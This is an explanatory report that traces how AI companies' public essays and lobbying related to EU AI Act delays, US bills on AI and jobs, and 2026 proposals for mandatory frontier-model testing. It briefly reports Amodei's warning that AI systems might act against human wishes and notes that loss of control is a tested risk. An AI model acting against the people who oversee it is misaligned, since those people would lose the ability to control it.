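Altman's threat came too late to have caused the lighter treatment. Parliament's committees had approved the separate category for powerful models on 11 May, almost two weeks before he spoke.

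In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the EU AI Act's proposed binding rules for general-purpose AI models with codes of conduct, a change the French AI company Mistral also wanted, but negotiators refused. The final Act of 2024 requires makers of these models, including OpenAI, to document them, and adds testing and incident reporting for the most powerful. It exempts open models from some of the documentation requirements unless they are among the most powerful.

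### Zuckerberg and Ek's article

In August 2024, three weeks after the Act entered into force, Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, the head of the Swedish music company Spotify, published an article in *The Economist* urging Europe to embrace open-source AI. They argued that Europe had plenty of open-source developers but that overlapping rules and inconsistent guidance were holding them back. They also opposed regulating "theoretical harms" in advance.

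Their most concrete complaint was about privacy law. Regulators had told Meta to delay training its models on public posts by European Facebook and Instagram users, and the two executives said this was because the regulators couldn't agree. The executives asked for clearer policies and more consistent enforcement. The EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion on AI training in December 2024, and the Irish regulator let Meta proceed in May 2025. The article probably made little difference, because the Irish regulator had requested the opinion to settle a disagreement it already knew about.

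Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, shared Zuckerberg and Ek's broader complaint and had much more influence. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked him to study why Europe's economy was falling behind. His report appeared less than three weeks after their article and criticised overlapping technology rules, including the AI Act and privacy law. The report was long and he had spent a year on it, so he didn't get the idea from them. After it appeared, the Commission made simplifying regulation one of its main goals.

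### The campaign for a two-year pause

By mid-2025, European standards bodies were badly behind schedule in writing the technical standards that companies with high-risk systems were supposed to follow to comply with the Act. The rules for those systems were due to apply in August 2026.

Governments raised the idea of a delay before the chief executives did. At a ministers' meeting on 6 June 2025, Poland promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. heise's *AI Regulation* reported that the Czech Republic wanted two more years for parts of the Act and that Germany was open to extending deadlines because the standards were late. The same day, the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said she didn't rule out postponing parts of the law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of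 the AI Act*, also mentions growing pressure from the US government.

American businesses also joined the campaign. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, supported Poland's idea on the day of the meeting. CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Apple, Meta and Google's parent company, then asked for a temporary suspension, as Stieffatre reported.

The European executives published their open letter on 3 July. In *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025), The Star counted 46 of them, including the heads of Airbus, Lufthansa, Mistral and ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. Kroet (2025) explains in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* that they asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The general-purpose rules were due to start within a month,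 and the Commission still hadn't published the code of practice explaining how to follow them.

The executives said they supported regulation in principle but found the EU's rules "unclear, overlapping, and increasingly complex". RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* quotes them as also welcoming "recent discussions" about postponing enforcement, so by their own account the debate had already begun.

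The next day, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier ruled out any pause or grace period, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The code came out on 10 July, and the rules for general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August, as planned. Mistral, which had just asked for a pause, signed the code, but Meta refused to sign.

Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, accused the Commission of "putting fundamental rights on the line in favour of Big Tech's corporate interests". Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, found some delay acceptable but worried that the law would lose momentum if the delay were long (both quoted by IAPP).

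### What the EU postponed

In September 2025 Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay as part of a larger package to simplify digital law. Parliament and the member states amended it, and the result entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

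| Rule | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | When standards are ready, by December 2027 at the latest | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | When standards are ready, by August 2028 at the latest | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | February 2027 | December 2026 |
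| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | No delay | No delay |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned |

The executives had asked for a two-year delay and got 16 months for high-risk uses. They got no delay for general-purpose models, the part of the law that mattered most to Mistral and to American AI companies. The law firm Steptoe points out that the new law doesn't suspend any obligation that already applied. Some of the smaller changes suited manufacturers better than AI developers. For example, AI in machinery will mostly come under the EU's existing machinery law.

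In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. They also mentioned consultations with "stakeholders", which would include companies, but named none.

The campaign for lighter rules continued. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, the chief executives of seven companies, including Mistral, SAP and Siemens, met von der Leyen and published a joint article complaining that Europe was "still debating regulation", The Stack reported.

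### Applying the tracing test

Zuckerberg's 2024 essay had little chance to influence the Commerce Department's report, because NTIA had nearly finished its work when the essay appeared. The case for influence is stronger with the AI Action Plan, which came after the essay and also treated open models as a way to keep the world on American technology. But Vance already favoured open models, and DeepSeek had given the whole administration a reason to. At most, the evidence suggests that Zuckerberg helped make the argument familiar. The policy has lasted, since neither Biden nor Trump restricted the release of open weights.

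The July 2025 letter also came too late to have started the push for a delay. A month before the executives asked for a two-year pause, Poland had proposed to "stop the clock" and the Czech Republic had suggested two years. The EU had already used the phrase that spring for a delay to its rules on companies' sustainability reports. Without the letter, the Commission would still have faced an August 2026 deadline with no standards in place. The letter may have helped a little by letting officials present the delay as a favour to European industry rather than to American technology companies.

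OpenAI's 2022 paper is the strongest case of influence in this section. It came before Parliament's text, and lawmakers dropped a specific amendment that OpenAI had asked them to drop. However, no official credited the company, and Google and Microsoft wanted the same overall result, so the paper was probably one influence among several. Unlike the other texts in this section, OpenAI didn't publish it. Staff sent it privately to officials working on the law, eight months before Altman made his threat in London.

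## Warnings of job losses and the bills that followed

AI executives have also warned that their products could put many people out of work. Altman published a plan for sharing AI's wealth in March 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and it had little effect on legislation. In May 2025 Amodei predicted mass unemployment when speaking to reporters, and within six months senators as different as Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley were repeating his figures.

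### Altman's plan to tax companies and land

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman expected software to do more and more of the work people are paid for, which would shift power from workers to the owners of capital. The title refers to the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He hoped AI and robots would make housing, education and most other things cheaper in a similar way, by cutting labour costs. But he thought most people would end up worse off unless governments taxed companies and land, which would hold most of the new wealth.

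Under Altman's plan, large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. An American Equity Fund would distribute both to every adult. He estimated that within a decade each adult could receive about $13,500 a year. Payments to 250 million adults would total about $3.4 trillion a year, not far below the roughly $4 trillion the federal government collected in 2021.

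The following year Altman discussed the essay with the tax economist Bill Gale, in a webinar that GovAI published as *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*. The host wanted to bring technologists and policy experts together. The plan doesn't seem to have led to a bill. A tax that large would be hard to pass at any time, and in 2021 American employers were complaining that they couldn't find enough workers.

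### Amodei's prediction

On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. American unemployment was about 4.2% at the time, so even a rise to 10% would have more than doubled it.

Amodei reasoned that companies mostly used AI to help employees do their jobs, but would soon use it to do those jobs instead, perhaps within two years. Axios reported that he and others feared companies would stop creating positions, then stop replacing people who left, and finally replace the people who remained. He also worried about democracy, because ordinary people's political leverage comes partly from the economic value they create. The published interview includes no calculation behind the 50% or the 10–20%, so the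 figures are best treated as an insider's judgement.

He mainly asked companies and government to warn people. He hoped other AI companies would publish data on how workers use their models, as Anthropic does in its Economic Index. He also suggested a "token tax", which would take perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn from people using their models and redistribute it.

According to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*, the prediction upset the Trump administration because the administration wanted to encourage AI development to compete with China. In June 2025, Anthropic followed the prediction with a programme to fund research on AI's economic effects and collect ideas for dealing with them.

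### The prediction in Congress

Sanders, the senior minority member of the Senate's health and labour committee, had his staff write a report on AI and jobs, *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025). Published on 6 October, it names Amodei in its summary, repeats his forecast of AI "spiking unemployment to 10 to 20%", and cites the Axios interview in a footnote. It gives more prominence to the staff's own forecast that nearly 100 million American jobs would be lost over ten years, which they reached by asking ChatGPT which tasks AI and automation could perform in each occupation. They admitted that the forecast had all of ChatGPT's limitations.

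The report recommends a tax on automation, a 32-hour week without loss of pay, and worker seats on company boards. Sanders supported most of these policies before Amodei's prediction, which gave him another reason to support them. He introduced a bill for the 32-hour week in 2024, and in 2019 he campaigned for workers to elect 45% of large companies' directors, the same share as in the report. The CHRO Association, a group of personnel executives, noted in its account of a Senate debate about AI at work that the report relied heavily on business leaders' own predictions. The account misidentified Amodei as the chief executive of OpenAI.

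On 5 November, Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to make companies report layoffs caused by AI. According to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025), they cited Amodei's warning and other forecasts as the reason. In the press release, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), Hawley repeated Amodei's numbers without naming him, saying "experts project AI could drive unemployment up to 10-20%". He also changed Amodei's "one to five years" to "the next five years".

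The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would apply to federal agencies and companies listed on the stock market. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, they would have to tell the Labor Department how many people they had:

- laid off, where the main reason was that AI had taken over the work;
- hired because of AI;
- decided not to replace because of AI, counted by vacant position;
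- begun to retrain because of AI.

The Labor Department would publish the data within another 30 days and write rules on which private companies to include. The bill sets no penalty for failing to report. It also leaves companies to judge whether a layoff was "substantially due" to AI. A company could blame AI for cuts caused by poor sales, or avoid mentioning AI to protect its reputation.

More bills followed, including two in one week of December that Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) covered alongside forecasts from Anthropic and Goldman Sachs. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could displace 6–7% of American workers. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on AI and employment in the year to mid-March 2026 and listed better data as one of the bills' two main priorities.

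### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a federal AI law, the Great American AI Act. The draft includes labour provisions, which the employment law firm Fisher Phillips describes in *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026). Most of the debate about the draft, however, concerned safety rules and preemption of state laws.

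Employers with at least 100 workers must already give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. If AI was a "substantial factor" in the layoff, the draft would require the employer to disclose this in the notice, describe the AI, estimate the percentage of the job losses it caused, and explain any attempt to retrain workers first. The draft would also create an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department and add questions about AI use to federal surveys.

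The two representatives wrote in a Bloomberg Government article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that this information would let people respond with "facts instead of guesswork". They did not name any executive. Their draft also came out six days before Amodei asked for better data in his June essay, so the essay can't have been the draft's source.

Two of the provisions have clearer origins elsewhere. New York State began asking about AI on its layoff notices in March 2025, two months before Amodei's prediction. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Workforce Research Hub at the Labor Department, with the same name and much the same tasks as the one in the provision.

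### The companies' proposals of 2026

OpenAI published a 13-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", on 6 April 2026. It proposed taxing automation and increasing safety-net payments automatically, according to *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund* (Cabili, 2026). OpenAI also suggested higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2026) reported that the proposals included incentives for companies to keep and retrain workers. OpenAI also proposed that companies try a four-day week without cutting pay.

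OpenAI's paper proposed a public wealth fund, reviving the main idea of Altman's 2021 essay. AI companies would provide part of the initial money, the fund would invest across the AI economy, and citizens would receive the returns directly. Fortune called this the paper's most radical proposal. OpenAI presented all of its proposals as a starting point for debate, so it committed itself to very little. Sanders's staff had recommended two of the other proposals, an automation tax and a shorter working week, six months earlier.

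In his June essay, which also called for mandatory safety testing, Amodei said governments should measure AI's effect on jobs much more closely. He also proposed tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which pays people part or all of the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he wrote, a large part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support, such as a universal basic income. Taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for it.

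Anthropic published a longer framework at the same time, and Fortune reported that it committed $200 million to research on such policies. Anthropic (2026) sorts its proposals by the unemployment rate:

- At about 5%, the government would offer wage insurance, training grants and tax credits for companies that move employees into new roles. It would also expand the investment accounts that it had begun to open for newborn children, partly with shares in AI companies.
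- At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits automatically and give basic support to people whose benefits had run out. Anthropic would also support rules that slow the rate at which companies replace workers, provided they apply to every company.
- Above historical peaks, it would need new taxes and new ways to share income, possibly including levies on AI use and a basic income.

Anthropic was fairly candid about the weaknesses of these ideas. American evidence suggests that wage insurance gets people back to work and pays for itself, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Tax credits for keeping staff can support unproductive companies and attract fraud.

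The framework is least specific about the most serious case. Unemployment of 20%, the top of Amodei's predicted range, would be the highest in the United States since the 1930s. Anthropic wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" on the new taxes and payments such a crisis might require, although Amodei had suggested a 3% token tax thirteen months earlier.

### Which remedies entered bills

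| Remedy | Executive or company proposal | Closest bill or draft |
|---|---|---|
| Better data on AI and jobs | Amodei, May 2025 (voluntary) and June 2026 | Hawley–Warner, November 2025; Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 |
| Money from the AI industry for workers | Amodei, May 2025; OpenAI, April 2026 | Kelly, September 2026 |
| Longer unemployment benefits when joblessness rises | OpenAI, April 2026; Anthropic, June 2026 | Wyden, October 2026 |
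| Wage insurance | Amodei, June 2026 | No clear match |
| Tax incentives to keep workers | OpenAI, April 2026; Amodei, June 2026 | No clear match |
| Basic income or a public wealth fund | Altman, 2021; OpenAI, April 2026; Amodei, June 2026 | No clear match |

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, came closest to redistribution. His bill would create an industry-funded AI Horizon Fund to support training, paid work that leads to a qualification, and a stronger safety net. In *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), which Kelly's office published, teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten calls the funding "a Big Tech tax". Kelly had outlined the fund in September 2025, after Amodei suggested a token tax but before either company published its 2026 proposals.

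On 23 October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill to double the length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the unemployment rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The bill resembles what both companies had proposed. But Wyden had wanted to tie benefits to the unemployment rate since the 2020 pandemic, so he didn't need either company to suggest it.

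### The evidence on jobs

In June 2026, early in the period Amodei had given, unemployment was 4.2%, with no sign of a rise to 10%. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that AI had had no significant effect on the American labour market so far. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, reports McCrory's finding that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among workers in less exposed jobs. McCrory also didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the next year.

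Young workers are the main exception. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is a large gap in the group Amodei was most worried about, but far short of the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs.

*Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found a similar pattern in hiring. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, with no discernible fall in the total number of employees. That fits the early steps Axios described, in which companies recruit fewer people before they dismiss anyone. However, central banks were also raising interest rates in late 2022, which slowed hiring independently of AI.

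Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so at least part of the decline must have another cause. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start office careers, at least in the United States. The one-year version of Amodei's warning has not come true, but the five-year version still could by 2030.

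Amodei's message changed. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that if AI did 90% of a job, people might do much more of the remaining 10%. In June he wrote that lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology. He presents each as a possibility, so the statements don't strictly contradict each other, but they make the prediction harder to test.

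The evidence also points to a gap in the bills. Layoff notices don't cover graduates who were never hired, and Hawley and Warner's bill would count positions that companies decide not to refill but not jobs they never create. Anthropic's framework recommends measuring what people can observe directly, such as how much a company uses AI, rather than asking managers what caused a layoff. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on another workforce-data bill in July, the economist Liya Palagashvili suggested linking businesses' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

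### Do the warnings advertise the product?

A prediction that AI will replace office workers is also a claim that AI is good enough to do their work, which may help sell it to employers. Axios noted that Amodei gave his May 2025 warning after a day on stage promoting Anthropic's latest models. He acknowledged that critics say "You're just hyping it up", and replied that those critics should ask themselves, "what if they're right?" That possibility is a reason to prepare for job losses, but it doesn't answer the charge that he had a commercial motive.

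Amodei's better answer was the token tax, which he said was "not in my economic interest". In the June 2026 essay, he added that he had warned governments and businesses so that they could adapt, not to be a "prophet of doom". By then, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that the company was using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy.

The warnings have also caused problems for Anthropic. They annoyed the administration, Sanders used them in a report attacking the industry, and McCrory publicly reported data that undercut them. They are therefore unlikely to be only advertising, though a sincere warning can still help sales. The lack of a published method behind the numbers is a better reason to doubt them than Amodei's motives are.

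### Why measurement advanced further than redistribution

On the tracing test, Amodei's May 2025 prediction is among the clearest cases of agenda-setting by an AI executive. It came before Sanders's report and the Hawley–Warner bill, its unusual range of 10–20% appears in both senators' material, and Sanders's staff attributed it to him. The evidence that it shaped the contents of any bill is much weaker. Amodei had asked for AI companies to share usage data voluntarily, while Hawley and Warner wanted employers in every industry to count layoffs. A 2018 House bill, the AI JOBS Act, had already called for a Labor Department report on AI and the workforce.

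Without Amodei, the senators would probably still have introduced bills on AI and jobs, though perhaps later and with less alarming numbers. Large employers were announcing cuts and mentioning AI, and in a statement published by the Economic Policy Institute, forty organisations pressed Congress to protect workers.

Measurement then advanced further mainly because people who disagree about AI can all support it. People who expect mass unemployment want early warning, and skeptics can expect the data to show that the fear was exaggerated. Hawley and Warner come from different parties, as do Obernolte and Trahan, while Kelly and Wyden are both Democrats. Google also endorsed several bipartisan bills on data and training, which would cost it far less than a new tax.

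Redistribution requires Congress to decide who pays, and how much, before anyone knows how many people will need help. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes the nature, timing and size of AI's economic effects as "highly uncertain", so it analyses several scenarios. Unemployment was near 4%, so no emergency forced the decision. The companies didn't force it either, since they had offered their most expensive ideas as subjects for discussion.

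Even efforts to measure AI's effect on jobs haven't advanced far, and none of these bills seems to have become law. The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* describes Warner's later Workforce Transparency Act as voluntary, so he may have concluded that mandatory reporting couldn't pass. If unemployment rose sharply, Congress might be more willing to spend money, and it could start from Wyden's and Kelly's bills.

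## The 2026 essays on mandatory testing and the federal bills

In his essay of 10 June 2026, "Policy on the AI Exponential", Amodei first asked Congress to require independent tests of the most powerful AI models and to let the government block or reverse the release of any that failed. He had asked for much less in January. The essay also proposed help for displaced workers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released their draft Great American AI Act on 4 June, and on 23 July they introduced a shorter bill that would let the government suspend a model. The essay came too late to influence the draft, but it could have influenced the changes made for the bill.

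### From transparency to testing

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei still favoured transparency laws. He advised people worried about AI to ask for "limited rules while we learn" whether the evidence supported stronger ones. He wrote that regulations often backfire and that extreme demands provoke a backlash. He thought much stronger action might become necessary, but that it would require better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" than anyone had at the time.

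By June Amodei had decided that the evidence now existed. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities. He expected that biological risks might follow soon, and that AI systems might act against human wishes not long after. He compared frontier models to cars, drugs and aeroplanes, and proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He thought governments might need harsher rules if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, but that they shouldn't write those rules yet.

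The June request is consistent with the January essay, in which he said what would change his mind. It is also close to what he asked the Senate for in 2023. Awkwardly, his main evidence was a product his own company had built.

### What Anthropic proposed

Anthropic (2026) published the details the same day in a policy paper, its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is the same as the EU's for its strictest model rules and a tenth of California's. Anthropic suggested adding a threshold based on capabilities later, since dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

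Developers would have to test for four risks:

- biological weapons;
- offensive cyber operations;
- loss of control of AI systems;
- automated research and development that could make the other three worse.

The developer would run the first tests itself, publishing a summary with each significantly more capable model and an overall risk report every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, it would have to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, examine the most capable models and publish its own opinion of the risks. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Anthropic thought a government agency should ideally be able to do this work too.

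Amodei wrote in his essay that the government should have the power to block models. The framework is less firm. It states that there should "ultimately" be a way to "block or deter" dangerous releases, but it gives lawmakers several options and says they could start with a lighter version. Under one option, the agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and never on its own assessment of the danger. Under another, the agency would have to sue.

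The comparison with aviation is therefore rather loose. The FAA certifies an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Anthropic's framework doesn't require certification, and the evaluator's main task is to review the six-monthly risk report, so a new model could apparently go on sale before any outsider had assessed it. If a problem emerged, the agency could stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict the model already on sale. This works more like a product recall than certification, though it is more power than any American AI law now gives a regulator.

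### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposed almost the opposite. It would require a government test before release but wouldn't let the tester block the release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST institute that the Trump administration had renamed, would evaluate the most capable models and recommend fixes. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response to them.

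The requirement would start only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a shortage of people or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wanted yearly audits of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, and periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organisations. Those assessments would first cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. This topic overlaps with Anthropic's fourth risk.

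The two companies also disagreed about preemption. OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which states try out safety laws first and Congress then adopts the common parts and overrides the state versions. Lehane (2026) was still promoting the idea for OpenAI in July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. A federal law based on the state laws that passed would start with rules the companies already mostly follow. OpenAI did say that Congress should treat the state laws as a foundation and go further.

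Anthropic did not want Congress to override state laws unless the federal rules at least matched the strongest measures in the company's framework. Even then, it wanted Congress to override only state laws on the specific functions Congress had taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks, and it wanted courts to resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour.

### Mythos and the order of events

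Anthropic told the Trump administration about Mythos on 7 April and said the model was too dangerous for public release, according to Steidler's *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* (2026). Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) reports that in the following months, officials who had been dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to preempt state safety laws began to talk about balancing innovation with safety. They even considered making developers get approval before release, as drug companies must.

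| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic tells the administration about Mythos Preview |
| April and May | Officials consider mandatory approval of frontier models |
| 21 May | Advocacy groups urge Representative Lori Trahan to abandon talks with Representative Jay Obernolte on preemption |
| 1 or 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary testing |
| 2 June | OpenAI's blueprint |
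| 4 June | Obernolte and Trahan release the draft Great American AI Act |
| 10 June | Amodei's essay and Anthropic's framework |
| 12 June | Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's Fable 5 model |
| 23 July | Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduce the FRONTIER Act |

The executive order set up a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to evaluate the offensive hacking abilities of frontier models before release. This fell well short of mandatory approval. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI wanted civilian scientists at CAISI to run these evaluations. Amodei welcomed the order but thought it moved only "incrementally". Both companies' June documents mention the order, so neither can have prompted it.

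The draft law needed both a Republican and a Democrat. Bullock writes that Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, and that Trahan said the Mythos announcement had motivated her. Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is an interview with Trahan from 10 June, the day Amodei's essay appeared, in which she said that Mythos had "demonstrated in an instant" that AI comes with enormous risk.

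Trahan had reasons besides Mythos. In a May op-ed, she compared AI's threat to workers with the closure of a clothing factory in her district, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). She also told Hendrix that Congress had failed to keep up with social media.

Trahan's negotiations with Obernolte were well under way before either company published its proposal. In their letter of 21 May, the advocacy groups called the talks "advanced" and noted that Trahan had told a reporter a deal could come within days (Tech Oversight Project, 2026). OpenAI's blueprint appeared two days before the 269-page draft, too late to have shaped it. OpenAI may still have influenced it privately, and Altman met congressional leaders that week.

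On 12 June, two days after Amodei asked for a government power to block models, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw it from everyone. FGS Global (2026) reported that officials cited a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and said that the same standard, applied across the industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The model was still offline two weeks later.

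Bullock took no side on whether the decision was justified, but objected that the government had improvised, using powers not designed for AI, and had given the company no due process. Even opponents of strict regulation could accept this argument for a federal law.

### From the draft to the bill

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, said the June draft would turn the leading state safety laws into national ones. The draft would also make large developers hire private verifiers, licensed by CAISI, to judge whether the developers' precautions were good enough. CAISI's budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years.

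Bullock called this the best federal framework so far but opposed passing it as written, because the preemption clause was too broad and vague and the draft didn't make clear what would happen if a verifier found a company's precautions inadequate. Unions and consumer groups also attacked the preemption clause. Trahan told Hendrix that preemption without a meaningful federal standard would be "a moratorium", and that she wouldn't sign onto one.

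The bill of 23 July has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and leaves out the draft's provisions on labour, cybersecurity and research. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations would have to publish a report with each new model, including the results of any risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
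- Large developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department.
- Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months on whether their precautions were adequate.

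The most important addition would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill uses the same threshold for a catastrophe as California's SB 53. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

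This would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The company would also have a right to a hearing. These provisions look like a response to the Fable 5 episode, although the sponsors' press release doesn't mention it.

### What each company got

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | Not specified | 10^26 |
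| Government test before release | Not required | Required, by CAISI | Not required |
| Outside review | Independent evaluator | Annual audit; certified assessors | Annual audit; licensed verifier for the very largest |
| Power to stop a model | Yes, with several options | No | In an emergency |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | Not specified | 72 hours |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Covered | Covered | Not a listed risk |
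| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | None |
| State laws displaced | Only on specific functions, and only by a strong federal law | Those on the same frontier risks | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports |

Both companies would get published safety frameworks, outside reviews and a single national standard for much of frontier safety, but not whistleblower protection, which the June draft had included in a limited form.

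The bill includes part of the blocking power Anthropic proposed. Its emergency order is stronger than some of Anthropic's options, because the secretary could act on the department's own finding without going to court first. But the order covers only imminent catastrophes, whereas Anthropic's framework would let an agency act on a missing evaluation or an unqualified evaluator. Anthropic also wanted penalties that grow with a company's revenue. The bill instead sets ordinary fines at $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a new violation, so the fines could be much larger than California's.

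The bill goes against Anthropic's advice on the compute threshold. Officials could raise the figure of 10^26 but not lower it. If better methods let companies train dangerous models with less computing, the law would not cover some of them.

The bill leaves out OpenAI's central proposal, a CAISI evaluation before release, and doesn't mention CAISI. A new under secretary of commerce would run the system, and the bill provides no money for it apart from registration fees. OpenAI had wanted developers to make the final decision about release, and under the bill they usually would. A company could apparently ignore its verifier's advice without breaking any rule if it replied on time and honestly, though the department's later regulations could require more.

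The bill also includes registration, which Altman had suggested in 2023 as an alternative to licensing. A large developer couldn't build or release a frontier model without registering, but it would only have to file a form and pay a fee.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, wanted further changes, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) indicates. Public Knowledge had criticised the draft but supported the bill.

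### Preemption before measurement

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan mainly objects that the blueprint specifies preemption in much more detail than the measurements the rest of the system depends on. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and few organisations are qualified to audit a frontier developer. Congress can displace state laws with one vote, but a working federal replacement would take years to build, and the state rules would be gone in the meantime.

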